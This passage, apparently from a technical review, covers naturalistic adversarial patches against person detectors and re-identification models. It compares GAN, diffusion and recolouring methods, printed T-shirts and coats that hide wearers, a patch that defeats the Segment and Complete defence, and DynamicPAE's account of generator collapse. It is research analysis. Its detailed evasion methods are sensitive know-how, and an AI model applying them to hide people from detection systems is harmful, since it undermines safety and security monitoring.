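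The search worked less well with simulated physical variation. Training with random rotation lowered mAP on rotated patches from 13.4% to 10.2%, but training with random shifts, creases, blur or partial covering did not help, even when the test used the same changes. With all the transformations at once, mAP was 60.4% for a patch trained with them and 63.4% for one trained without, so neither patch was much better than a plain grey one. Blur and covering also often made the search unstable and the patches unrealistic. The researchers suspect that the GAN's latent space may contain no patch that withstands all these changes. If so, using a frozen generator avoids unstable training but limits the search to a smaller set of patterns, which may exclude the ones that EoT would find in pixel space.

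### Training a GAN with the attack, or before it

Freezing the generator would be unnecessary if joint training worked as well. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner, 2022) compared the two approaches in digital tests on YOLOv3. The patch stays in a fixed place in the image and is meant to make the detector miss all the objects around it, including those it does not cover. This is harder than hiding one person wearing the patch.

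For joint training, they used DCGAN, a small GAN, and 1,385 photographs of flowers. The patch's latent vector and the GAN's weights changed together, and the result depended on which loss updated the generator and when:

- When the detector's loss changed only the latent vector, the patches came out badly distorted and had no effect on nearby objects.
- When the detector's loss also updated the generator, after its ordinary GAN step, the patches looked like flowers but the attack was weak. The flower changed during training, from a dandelion to a daisy.
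- When the generator had only one update per round, after those of the discriminator and the patch, more objects disappeared from the detector's output, but the patches stopped resembling flowers.

Patches from the frozen generators instead grew darker as the search went on, and BigGAN's daisy eventually turned completely black. This may have happened because darkness itself weakens detection. A plain black square lowered YOLOv3's average precision for people from 80.3% to 55.2%. Randomly changing the brightness, contrast and noise during the search kept the flowers visible, but slightly weakened the attack for one picture with DCGAN.

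The final comparison used patches optimised on 1,101 pictures and tested on 45 others. Overall mAP is a poor measure for comparing the methods, because the black square alone reduced it from 43.8% to 4.2%. Average precision for people distinguishes them better.

| Patch | Average precision for people |
|---|---|
| None | 80.3% |
| Black square | 55.2% |
| Pixels optimised directly with PGD | 28.4% |
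| Frozen BigGAN, two patches with random brightness and contrast | 32.0% and 39.3% |
| Frozen DCGAN, with random brightness and contrast | 41.2% |
| DCGAN trained jointly with the attack | 46.0% |

By this measure, making the patches look natural weakened the attack by 4 to 18 percentage points. The frozen BigGAN produced the most natural patches and the strongest attack of the three GAN approaches, but Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried joint training only with the much smaller DCGAN. When both the frozen and jointly trained versions used DCGAN, the frozen version's attack was stronger by about 5 points, but its patch was no longer recognisable as a flower. Freezing may therefore help largely because it allows the use of a generator that would take too much compute to train for the attack.

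### Patches from diffusion models

Diffusion models produce better and more varied images than GANs, so researchers soon searched them too. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey of 50 papers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) distinguish two ways to use a frozen diffusion model in an attack: changing one of its latents, or adding an attack gradient at every denoising step, which they call guidance. The patch methods below change a latent, mostly in Stable Diffusion, which removes noise from a compressed version of the picture and then decodes the result into pixels. A text prompt specifies what the picture should show.

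Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, began with a generated picture, such as a dog. In each iteration, they added noise to its latent $x_0$, removed the noise again in three steps with the same prompt, pasted the decoded patch onto people and computed the detector's loss. They then used the gradient to change the original latent. The noisy latent is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

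where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. If $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, for example, the result is 0.8 times the patch plus 0.6 times the noise.

The best noise level was between 40% and 60% of the maximum. Below about 30%, the patches resembled those from the GAN method. Above about 70%, the gradient vanished. The formula explains part of this, because the gradient that returns to $x_0$ contains the factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which is zero at full noise, where the patch no longer influences the output.

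Lin and colleagues asked 114 people whether patches looked natural. The table shows their answers alongside the average mAP on six detectors. Each naturalistic patch was optimised for the detector on which it was tested, whereas Thys and colleagues' patch, made by optimising pixels directly, was trained only against YOLOv2.

| Method | Average mAP on six detectors | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|
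| Thys and colleagues, pixels | 14.9% | 2.6% |
| Hu, Kung and colleagues, GAN | 21.8% | 14.0% |
| Lin and colleagues, diffusion | 18.2% | 69.3% |

The diffusion patches were both stronger and more natural than the GAN patches, so a better generator can improve both qualities. Unconstrained pixels still gave the strongest attack, even though Thys and colleagues' patch was at a disadvantage on five of the six detectors. Naturalness scores also depend heavily on the survey. In Hu, Kung and colleagues' own surveys, between 62.5% and 75% of the 24 people in each judged their GAN patches natural. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), which adds loss terms to blend a patch with clothing, still lists naturalness as a limitation.

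The printed diffusion patches also worked. On T-shirts filmed from about two metres, they lowered YOLOv4-tiny's mAP to 23.3% indoors and 22.7% outdoors.

A natural-looking patch can also defeat a defence that looks for unnatural patterns. With Segment and Complete, which finds patches and removes them before detection, YOLOv2's mAP rose from 2.7% to 24.5% against Thys and colleagues' patch, but was only 11.6% against a diffusion patch. The defence probably failed against the diffusion patch because its training patches looked like noise. After Lin and colleagues retrained it on 10,000 pictures with diffusion patches, mAP rose to 29.2%.

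### What back-propagating through denoising costs

Computing the gradient in the ordinary way requires storing the intermediate results of every denoising step. According to the supplement to *Diffusion to Confusion*, this takes about 4.1 GB of memory per step, plus 6.2 GB for everything else. Five steps need about 27 GB, more than the 24 GB on the researchers' graphics card.

They compared three ways around this, each with five denoising steps and 100 passes through the training pictures. Gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed, took 8 hours and 32 minutes. The adjoint method took 2 hours and 48 minutes. It treats denoising as a continuous process and solves a second differential equation backwards, so its memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

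The fastest version took 14 minutes. It generates the patch once, adds up the detector's gradients over the whole training set, then backpropagates through the denoising steps. It therefore updates the latent once per pass over the training set instead of after every batch, so comparing versions by number of passes does not compare them at the same amount of optimisation.

Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024), in *BadPatch*, approximate the gradient instead. They start from a picture the user chooses and run denoising in reverse to obtain a noisy latent halfway through the process. They change this latent within a fixed limit and denoise it in 25 steps. The exact derivative of one denoising step has the form

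$$\frac{d z_{t-1}}{d z_t} = s_t + c_t\,\frac{d\varepsilon_\theta}{d z_t}$$

where $z_t$ is the latent at noise level $t$, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, and $s_t$ and $c_t$ are numbers that depend only on the noise levels. They drop the second term, which is the one that requires the stored results. Multiplied over all the steps, the remaining factors $s_t$ give a single constant. The program therefore changes the halfway latent in the direction that would improve the finished one, and ignores how the network would react to the change.

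The halfway point is a compromise here too. When Wang, Ma and Jiang went back to pure noise and used all 50 steps, small changes grew and the picture often lost its meaning. Their loss averages over all the people wearing the patch, whereas the GAN method and *Diffusion to Confusion* use only the most confident detection in each picture, which Wang, Ma and Jiang say makes the search slower and less stable. They report attacks about as strong as those of unnatural patches.

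### Prompts and guidance

The prompt keeps the search close to recognisable pictures. When Lin and colleagues dropped it after generating the first picture, the patch no longer looked natural, but mAP hardly changed: it was 8.2%, compared with 8.5% for a dog patch made with a prompt.

Guidance strength, a setting within the diffusion model itself, controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. At each step, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and combines the estimates:

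$$\tilde\varepsilon = w\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{prompt}} + (1-w)\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{empty}}$$

With $w = 1$, the result is just the estimate with the prompt. The common value of 7.5 exaggerates the difference between the estimates with and without the prompt. If those estimates for one number are 0.5 and 0.4, respectively, the result is $7.5\times0.5 - 6.5\times0.4 = 1.15$. Lin and colleagues tried values from 1 to 20, and mAP stayed between roughly 8% and 14%, so the attack did not depend on one particular setting.

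When the patch should resemble a given picture, strong guidance exaggerates differences that add up and move the reconstruction away from that picture. Wang, Ma and Jiang therefore run the reverse process with $w = 1$. They then generate with $w = 7.5$, adjusting the empty prompt's embedding at each step until the model reproduces the original picture almost exactly, and begin the attack after that.

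Other methods differ in what they search. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) also uses a pretrained model's latent space and reports digital and physical tests. *AdvLogo* (2024) alters the latent at the last timestep through its frequencies rather than its individual values. *Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch* (2024) uses the prompt to match the patch to its surroundings, for example by asking for green patterns in a forest, and adds two losses to keep the patch close to the prompt. Each type of environment needs its own hand-written prompt and a new search.

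### A trained network in front of a frozen one

Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, replaced the repeated search with a trained network that outputs the latent change. They used it to attack re-identification models, which look for pictures of the same person taken by other cameras. The generator takes a picture of the person and, for impersonation, a picture of the target, and outputs a patch in one pass. During training, the program pastes the patch at random positions with random distortions.

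Because these patches were conspicuous and hard to print, the researchers tried two ways of making them more natural. One was to add a discriminator, as in the attack GANs of 2018 and 2019, but they gave no separate results for it. The other was to have the generator output an offset $\delta$, which they added to the finished latent of a frozen diffusion model before decoding it. A penalty keeps the offset small. The gradient passes through the decoder but not the denoising steps, which avoids the memory problem. However, no denoising follows the change, so only the decoder and the penalty keep the patch natural.

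The table shows how well two models still found the right person. mAP measures how high the correct pictures rank in the search results. The generator was trained against OSNet and had no access to ResNet-50.

| Patch | OSNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% |
| Random pattern | 75% | 68% |
| Generated, no realism constraint | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Generated through the diffusion model | 5% | 43% |

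Making the patch look natural weakened the attack only slightly against the model used in training, but greatly against ResNet-50, whose top result was still the right person 87% of the time. Claudel and colleagues suggest that requiring realism leaves less room for adversarial features that transfer between models.

In impersonation attacks, one trained generator handled many targets and succeeded in 27% of cases against a face-recognition model. The loss rewards the generator for using the target's picture, as it does for the class label in Vax-a-Net. In evasion attacks, the generator could produce the same patch for everyone and still get a low loss, and the study does not measure how much the patches differ between people. It leaves physical tests to future work.

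### Recolouring a pattern that already works

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CAPGen*, adapt a patch to its surroundings without any image generator. They group the pixels of photographs of the environment into three clusters and take the average colour of each. The program then optimises, for every pixel of the patch, three weights $m_1, m_2, m_3$ that determine which of these base colours it gets. The colour of the pixel is

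$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} c_k r_k, \qquad r_k = \frac{m_k^{10}}{m_1^{10}+m_2^{10}+m_3^{10}}$$

where $c_k$ are the base colours. The tenth power makes the choice almost exclusive: weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give the first colour a share of about 99.9%. The formula remains differentiable, so the attack gradient can still change the pattern.

To find out whether pattern or colour matters more, Li and colleagues took patches made with Thys and colleagues' method and recoloured them with two randomly chosen sets of three colours. They compared these with patches whose patterns they had optimised with the same colours fixed from the start, and with random patterns in those colours. The table gives the mAP on the INRIA pictures, averaged over six detectors.

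| Patch | Colour set 1 | Colour set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective pattern, recoloured | 22.9% | 26.1% |
| Pattern optimised with the colours fixed | 48.0% | 48.2% |
| Random pattern | 82.4% | 82.2% |

mAP was 89.5% without a patch and 19.6% with the effective pattern in its original colours. Recolouring the pattern raised mAP by only 3 to 7 points on average, while the same colours in a random pattern lowered it no more than plain grey did. For YOLOv3, however, the second colour set raised mAP from 33.7% to 51.1%.

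Li and colleagues conclude that patterns matter more than colours, citing the large gap between the first two rows as evidence. But both rows contain optimised patterns in identical colours, so the gap has more to do with how the patterns were found. Optimising freely and recolouring afterwards may be easier than searching with three colours. The gap was also much smaller for two other detectors, FCOS and RetinaNet, with averages of 6.2% and 9.8%. The gap disappeared when the researchers tested patches from Faster R-CNN across all six detectors. The comparisons with the original and random patterns are better evidence for their conclusion.

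People rated the naturalness of the recoloured patches at 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.7 for the original patches and 5.9 for ordinary textures. Printed coats in snow and among shrubs also hid their wearers from YOLOv5s, but the paper gives no success rates for the coats.

A scene-conditioned generator may need to learn very little if its patches only have to blend in. Three colours are nine numbers, and clustering finds them without any training. Li and colleagues changed only the colours, so their results don't show whether a different pattern for each scene would make the attack stronger. Patches that change colour from scene to scene may still all have the same pattern, so colour variation alone doesn't rule out mode collapse in a trained generator.

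## 2024 to 2025: why a generator trained under simulated physical variation ignores the scene

Searching inside a frozen generator avoids unstable training, but it usually produces one static patch or requires a new search for every scene. Hu and colleagues instead trained a generator on many scenes under random physical variation, which PhysGAN, Vax-a-Net and GDPA had each done only in part. Without an additional training objective, the generator produced almost the same patch for every scene. *DynamicPAE*, first posted in December 2024 and revised in 2025, attributes this to the random variation, which prepares a patch for the physical world but also makes the training signal so noisy that the generator hardly learns to use its input.

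### Nearly identical patches that still work

Hu and colleagues trained on COCO photographs with about 60,000 boxes around people. For each person, the generator receives a picture of the area around the patch, a randomly distorted picture of the whole scene, and the patch's location. It compresses these into a latent vector of 512 numbers, then decodes the vector into a 256-by-256-pixel patch. The program then pastes the patch onto the person with random variation. In the standard setting, the patch sits between 40% and 60% of the way across the person's box, its size varies by up to a fifth, and it rotates by up to 9 degrees either way. Brightness, saturation and contrast also vary slightly.

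Hu and colleagues report that a generator trained only on the attack loss always produced nearly identical patches, whether or not the optimiser used techniques such as momentum, which averages recent gradients.

The collapsed generator's patches still misled the detector, lowering YOLOv5s's AP50 from 79.0% to 22.8% (29.3% in the first version of the paper). The three static methods tested in the paper lowered it only to between 39.3% and 48.2%, although Hu and colleagues write that collapse weakens the attack to about the level of static patches. Either the generator had found a better shared patch than those methods, or the faint differences between its patches mattered. Pasting the patch for one scene into all the others would show which, because AP50 would stay near 22.8% if the differences were irrelevant.

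### Splitting the gradient in two

Hu and colleagues follow a patch $\delta$ from one training step to the next and split the gradient of the attack loss into two parts. Up to a sign, their equation is

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \delta^{(t)} - \eta\,\big[\,f^{(t)}(Z,\delta) + g^{(t)}(\delta)\,\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $Z$ the latent vector. The part $f$ depends on the scene, through $Z$, and is the only part from which the generator can learn to adapt. The part $g$ is the same whatever the scene.

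They introduce $g$ as the noise from the random transformations but also assume its average is large, because earlier work had found single patterns that mislead a model on many different images. So $g$ combines a steady push towards a universal pattern with noise that averages out to zero but can be large in any single step.

The noise can be large because a small change in the patch's placement may change the gradient a lot. The attack loss here is the detector's highest confidence among the boxes that sufficiently overlap the person. If the patch shifts slightly, a different box may become the most confident, and the gradient then comes from another part of the detector's output.

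A toy case with invented numbers shows how this could lead to collapse. Suppose that in one kind of scene, making a certain pixel brighter would help the attack slightly, so that $f = 0.05$ for that pixel, and that random placement adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of $n$ draws has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the signal to reach two standard errors,

$$0.05 = \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad n = 1{,}600.$$

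Suppose also that brightening the pixel helps in every scene, with a universal push of 0.5. This push reaches two standard errors after only 16 draws, or half a batch of 32 pictures, and the draws can come from any scene. If one training picture in a hundred shows the kind of scene in question, collecting 1,600 relevant draws takes 5,000 batches. By then the universal push has changed the patch, so the earlier draws were taken with a different patch.

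### The ratio of mutual information to entropy

Hu and colleagues express the weakness of the scene signal as a condition that they call the limited feedback information restriction:

$$\frac{I(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L};\,Z)}{H(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})} < \epsilon$$

The entropy $H$ in the denominator measures how uncertain the gradient is before one knows anything about the scene. The mutual information $I$ in the numerator measures how much knowing the latent vector reduces that uncertainty. The threshold $\epsilon$ is small.

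For example, if the gradient could take 1,024 equally likely values, its entropy would be 10 bits, because it takes ten yes-or-no questions to identify one of them. If knowing the latent vector narrowed the choice to 512 values, 9 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the mutual information would be 1 bit and the ratio 0.1. If the latent vector carried no information about the gradient, the ratio would be zero.

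Hu and colleagues conclude from this condition that $f$ is much weaker than $g$. Training may then get stuck in a local minimum that $g$ determines, however long it runs, and the generator produces the same patch for every input.

### How random placement slows down PGD

Hu and colleagues ran PGD on individual COCO images under random placement to provide evidence that the gradient is noisy. PGD has no generator that could collapse, so these tests isolate the effect of random variation on the search itself. They varied the number of steps and the number of random placements that PGD averages over in each step, as in EoT. The table shows the resulting AP50 for two detectors.

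| Placements per step | Steps | Placements in total | YOLOv5s | YOLOv8n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 128 | 50.4% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 128 | 512 | 38.1% | 65.9% |
| 1 | 512 | 512 | 38.0% | 65.1% |
| 16 | 128 | 2,048 | 29.0% | 60.2% |
| 4 | 512 | 2,048 | 27.5% | 58.4% |
| 1 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 27.0% | 57.7% |

The result depends almost entirely on the total number of placements. Averaging four placements in each of 128 steps works about as well as taking 512 steps with one placement each, as one would expect if PGD were mainly averaging out noise. With one placement per step, each fourfold increase in steps lowered AP50 on YOLOv5s by 11 or 12 points, with little sign of levelling off, so even the longest search had probably not converged.

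With position, size and angle fixed, PGD brought YOLOv5s down to 48.0% after 8 steps, 11.5% after 32 and 1.7% after 512. PGD lowered this figure far more in 32 steps with fixed placement than in 2,048 steps with random placement.

However, the two sets of results may come from different datasets. Hu and colleagues write that they ran the fixed-placement test on INRIA, but the AP50 they give without an attack is 79.0%, which is the value for COCO, while the value for INRIA is 91.7%. In their main results, PGD with random placement and 2,048 steps reached 28.3% on INRIA. The fixed-placement figure of 11.5% is much lower than both this and the 27.0% on COCO, so the conclusion holds whichever dataset they used. Their supplement also reports, from tests on both datasets, that PGD does better with fixed placement.

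### A noisier gradient or a harder problem?

Random placement also makes the task itself harder, because the patch has to work in positions that PGD never tried. With fixed placement, PGD can tailor the patch to the exact position used in the test. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that PGD with EoT is best understood as a transfer attack, because it optimises a pattern against the average of many random settings but the test uses a single new one. In its measurements, the direction that EoT computed matched the ideal direction only slightly better than a direction computed for a different random setting did.

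Both effects probably contribute to the gap. Under the same random placement on COCO, Hu and colleagues' finished generator, which they trained with an added reconstruction task, brought YOLOv5s down to 16.3%, compared with 27.0% for PGD. Patches at least that strong therefore exist, and more than 10 points of PGD's shortfall come from its search failing to find them.

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) provides independent evidence that noise slows the search. It tests attacks on classifiers that, as a defense, apply random changes such as blur, noise and rotation to every picture before classifying it. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the usual attack with EoT lowered accuracy only from 89% to 71%, while an improved attack lowered it to 6%. The improved attack used a different loss, gave more weight to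 gradients that bypass some of the network's layers, and combined several kinds of momentum. Among the losses and gradient changes compared, the strongest attacks had the gradients that varied least from one random draw to the next. Even the best attack took more than 1,000 steps to level off, whereas about 10 steps of PGD are enough for an ordinary classifier.

Sitawarin and colleagues also treated random placement as a transfer problem and tried four techniques that make adversarial examples transfer better. Only one helped consistently, and the other three made the attack weaker, so treating placement this way does not by itself lead to a better attack.

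These experiments support only half of the noise account. PGD works on one image at a time, so both the scene-dependent and universal parts of the gradient help it. Its slow progress shows that the gradient as a whole is noisy, but not that the scene-dependent part is much weaker than the universal part.

### The link to obfuscated gradients

Hu and colleagues compare simulated physical variation to a known kind of defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences and found that seven of them resisted attacks mainly because their gradients were of little use to an optimiser. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They call such gradients obfuscated and distinguish three types:

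- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for example because a defence rounds the pixel values.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence alters the image or the network at random. A single draw then gives a poor estimate of the average gradient, and averaging many draws with EoT corrects this.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence passes the image through a very long chain of computations.

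Random placement makes the gradients stochastic but does not shatter them, because Hu and colleagues paste the patch with a differentiable transformation. Their PGD results also resemble one of the 2018 study's warning signs, that attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it. PGD follows the gradient for each test image, yet it did worse than a generator that computes no gradients after training.

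The comparison has limits. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reserve the term for defences whose design makes the gradient useless, and nobody designs the movements of a pedestrian or a camera. In the cases they study, the attack fails until the attacker gets a better gradient. A collapsed generator already misleads the detector, but its outputs lack variety. EoT may not add that variety, because it gives a more accurate estimate of the average gradient, and that average includes the push towards a universal pattern.

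### Two other kinds of collapse

Collapse in an ordinary GAN comes from training two networks against each other. The generator can fool the discriminator with a few images until the discriminator learns to reject them, and then the generator switches to others. Real images are varied, so a GAN that produces only a few images does not meet its training objective. Hu and colleagues' generator has no discriminator, and the victim's weights are fixed, so the victim never learns to resist a repeated patch, and nothing in the attack loss penalises repetition.

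A variational autoencoder can suffer from posterior collapse. Its training adds noise to the latent vector and penalizes storing information about the input there, so the encoder may stop providing that information if the decoder can do without it. Hu and colleagues point out that this noise is added to the latent vector to make the penalty work, while the noise in their case comes from the task itself, after the generator has produced the patch.

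Their experiments support this distinction. They compared three ways of treating the latent vector, one of which put no penalty on it. They report that without the reconstruction task, the generator produced a single static patch in all three cases, so the penalty cannot be the cause.

### Does the derivation hold?

Hu and colleagues assume that the mutual information is small but do not measure it. A simpler way to test the same idea would be to fix a scene, compute the gradient for several hundred random placements, average the results, and repeat this for many scenes. The differences between the averages would show the strength of $f$, and the spread within each scene would show the strength of the noise. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the spread of gradients in a similar way for their attacks.

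The condition is also too easy to satisfy. Identifying one of 60,000 training examples takes less than 16 bits, while the gradient for a patch of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. If each number contributed a tenth of a bit of entropy, the total would be nearly 20,000 bits. Even a latent vector that identified the example perfectly would then give a ratio below 0.1%, not counting any information it carries about the patch's placement.

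Vax-a-Net would also satisfy the condition, but it did not collapse in this way. Its class label, one of ten, carries about 3.3 bits, and each patch has 12,288 numbers. Assuming the same tenth of a bit per number, the ratio is about 0.3%. The generator still learned to make different patches for different classes under random position, size and rotation, so a small ratio does not imply collapse.

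The next step in the derivation relies on rate-distortion theory, which describes how accurately one can reconstruct a quantity from a limited number of bits. If the latent vector provides very few bits about the gradient, it can predict only a small part of it. For a single number with a bell-shaped signal of power $S$ and independent bell-shaped noise of power $N$, the mutual information is

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

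In the toy case, $S/N = 0.05^2 = 0.0025$ and $I$ is about 0.002 bits, so a weak signal does carry very little information. But the condition limits the ratio of $I$ to $H$, which can be small even when the signal is not weak. If the signal were as strong as the noise, $I$ would be half a bit, and with an entropy of 10 bits the ratio would be only 0.05. Recording the gradient more precisely also lowers the ratio, because each extra binary digit adds about a bit to $H$ and hardly changes $I$. No particular value of $\epsilon$ therefore marks the point at which collapse should begin.

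The conclusion that training may get stuck however long it runs needs more than noise. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a standard result for optimisation with noisy gradients. For a smooth, convex problem, the error after $T$ steps is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\sigma$ bounds the size of the noise. Four times as many steps halve the second term, so noise that averages to zero delays convergence but does not prevent it. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the result is only a guide here. Still, 256 passes through 60,000 boxes, the schedule that Hu and colleagues give, amount to about 15 million examples. In the toy case, roughly 150,000 of them would show the relevant kind of scene, almost a hundred times the 1,600 needed.

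The universal push cannot keep the generator at a shared patch by itself either. Suppose a patch has one adjustable value $p$, and the attack loss is $(p-1)^2$ in scene A and $(p+1)^2$ in scene B. The best shared value is 0, with a loss of 1 in each scene. A static patch stays at 0 because the two gradients, −2 and +2, cancel. But a generator that can tell the scenes apart could move to 1 in A and −1 in B, where the loss is zero. If it stays at 0, something else must be keeping it there. Noise might hide the difference between the scenes for most of the training, the network might be unable to separate them, or each scene's loss might have a local minimum near the shared patch. Hu and colleagues suspect that good scene-specific patches are rare and hard to find, which fits the last possibility.

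### Limited capacity, a universal patch or a weak incentive

The generator's size or design is unlikely to explain the collapse. A network unable to produce varied patches would collapse with or without noise, but this one produced clearly different patches once Hu and colleagues added the reconstruction task, and AP50 on YOLOv5s fell from 22.8% to 14.9%.

Alternatively, one patch may be best for every scene, in which case a generator that always outputs it has learned the right answer. The lower AP50 with the added task shows that the collapsed generator had not found the best solution against YOLOv5s, although part of the gain could come from a better shared pattern rather than from adaptation. Against YOLOv3-m, the added task lowered AP50 only from 8.2% to 6.2%, so a nearly universal patch may be almost as good as an adapted one.

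GDPA's partial collapse is harder to explain by random transformations, because Li and Ji trained it without any. The first version of *DynamicPAE* also includes generators trained with fixed position, size and angle. Adding the reconstruction task still lowered their AP50 from 16.0% to 9.7%, although a stricter measure that also counts detections with very low confidence worsened slightly, from 21.6% to 23.7%.

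A weak incentive to adapt the patch to the scene could explain collapse in both systems. If a shared patch already works in most scenes, $f$ is small even without noise. The variety of scenes may add to the problem, because all scenes update the same weights. When a particular change would help only a few scenes, the gradients from all the others act as noise. If this explanation is right, random placement worsens an existing tendency to collapse.

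Hu and colleagues call for more accurate models of what makes the training hard. Averaging over more random placements of each scene's patch while training the generator, as they did for PGD, could separate the explanations. As the number of placements grows, the patches should differ more between scenes if noise from placement causes the collapse, but stay nearly the same if a weak incentive causes it.

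## 2024 to 2025: adding a reconstruction task and stabilising the training

Hu and colleagues also trained their collapsed generator to reconstruct the part of the scene that the patch covers. This part differs from scene to scene, so a generator that always outputs the same patch gets a high reconstruction loss. The added task led to more varied patches and stronger attacks, but it also made the training unstable. The gradients grew without limit until the researchers added a penalty on the latent vector.

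### One training step

In each step, the program draws a batch of pictures and assigns each one an attack weight $\lambda$. A quarter get $\lambda = 0$, a quarter get $\lambda = 1$, and the rest get random values in between.

The right patch depends on $\lambda$, so the generator receives it as an input. The encoder first turns the attacker's view of the scene into a latent vector $Z$, and the program then adds an encoding of $\lambda$:

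$$Z' = Z + \mathrm{MLP}\big(-\log \max(\lambda,\, e^{-10})\big)$$

MLP is a small neural network whose input is 0 for $\lambda = 1$, about 0.7 for $\lambda = 0.5$ and 2.3 for $\lambda = 0.1$. The logarithm would be infinite for $\lambda = 0$, so the formula caps the input at 10. The decoder turns $Z'$ into a patch, and the program pastes the patch onto the person with the usual random variation.

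The attack loss is the same as before. The reconstruction loss compares the whole picture without the patch, $X$, and with it, $X'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{inv}} = \mathrm{MSE}(X, X') + \mathrm{LPIPS}(X, X')$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between pixels. LPIPS compares features that a pretrained network extracts from the two pictures, and serves as a measure of how different they look to a person. For each picture, the program combines the two losses:

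$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda} = \lambda(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} + (1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{inv}}$$

$\alpha$ sets the overall balance between the tasks. It has to be close to 1 because a small patch changes little of the picture, which keeps the reconstruction loss small. Suppose the attack loss is 0.6 and the reconstruction loss is 0.02. With $\alpha = 0.97$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the weighted losses are 0.009 and 0.0097, which are nearly equal. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they would be 0.15 and 0.005, and the reconstruction task would have little influence on the generator's training.

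In this formula, $\lambda = 1$ gives a pure attack and $\lambda = 0$ gives pure reconstruction. One sentence in the paper reverses these values, but the tests of the strongest attack use $\lambda = 1$, consistent with the formula.

The total loss also includes the total variation of the patch, the penalty on the latent vector, and an ordinary VAE loss. To compute the VAE loss, the network encodes and reconstructs photographs from the dataset, which is meant to preserve its ability to represent natural images. The program then updates the generator's weights and $\alpha$.

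The user chooses $\lambda$ after training. Against YOLOv5s, AP50 was 78.2% at $\lambda = 0$, almost the same as without a patch, and fell to 74.4% at 0.2, 43.8% at 0.5, 22.5% at 0.8 and 14.9% at 1. One trained network can therefore produce patches ranging from harmless to strong, whereas Sharif and colleagues had to fix one weight before training their eyeglass generator.

### Why copying the scene can help the attack

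The reconstruction term is zero for pictures with $\lambda = 1$, so their gradient is as noisy as before. If the reconstruction task improves the pure attack, it must do so through the weights, which the generator shares across all values of $\lambda$.

According to Hu and colleagues, the reconstruction loss helps because it adds feedback that depends strongly on the scene. The generator's input includes a picture of the area around the patch, so the generator has most of the information it needs to make the copy. To succeed, the encoder has to store details of the scene and the decoder has to use them. The attack loss can then adjust existing differences between patches instead of having to create them from noise.

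The intermediate values of $\lambda$ may also help the generator reach a better patch that it would miss if trained on the attack alone. Suppose a patch has a single brightness value, and in one scene the attack loss has a low point of 0.4 at brightness 0.2, which works in most scenes, and another of 0.1 at brightness 0.8, which works only in this one. A generator trained on the attack alone learns 0.2 from the other scenes and stays there, because small changes in either direction increase the loss. Suppose also that the scene has brightness 0.9. At $\lambda = 0$ the generator learns to output 0.9, and as $\lambda$ rises, the best nearby value moves gradually from 0.9 to 0.8. A generator whose output changes smoothly with $\lambda$ then arrives at the better patch. This only works if a good patch exists near the scene's appearance.

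Training the generator to reproduce the covered area upside down could show which of the two effects matters. The generator would still have to use the scene, but it would start learning the attack from an upside-down copy instead of one that matches the scene.

Hu and colleagues take the success of the reconstruction task as support for their theory that noise from random placement causes the collapse. However, both effects would also help a generator that has only a weak incentive to adapt. Their experiment with GDPA, the generator that chooses a pattern and a position for each picture, gives some support to this second explanation, because the task helped even without noise from placement. GDPA trains without random physical variation, yet adding the task raised its attack success rate from 78.9% to 88.6% after 100 passes through the data. The starting figure looks fair, since Li and Ji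 themselves had reported 76.4% on faces with patches covering 2% of the picture, where the thorough version of ROA reached 64.5%.

### Two tasks together make the gradients explode

To find the cause of the instability, Hu and colleagues trained the same network on ordinary pictures only, on attack patches only, and on both, and recorded the largest gradient of any weight. It stayed normal in the first two cases. With both, it began to grow after about 30,000 steps and kept growing until the numbers were too large for the computer to represent. The largest gradients were in the decoder that produces the patches.

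They call the underlying problem latent evasion. Because the attack gradient is noisy, a new kind of patch takes many steps to emerge, during which the latent vectors and the weights keep moving in the same direction and growing. The last layer limits the patch's pixels to the range from 0 to 1, but nothing limits the layers before it. The researchers think that abrupt differences between the patches for different scenes make the growth worse.

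Growth in the latent vector can reinforce itself. In a layer that multiplies its input by weights, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the input, so making the latent vector ten times as long makes these gradients ten times as large. The weights then change faster, and larger weights produce larger gradients for the latent vector.

The remedy is to add the squared length of the latent vector to the loss:

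$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}} = \gamma\,\lVert Z\rVert_2^2 + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{tv}$$

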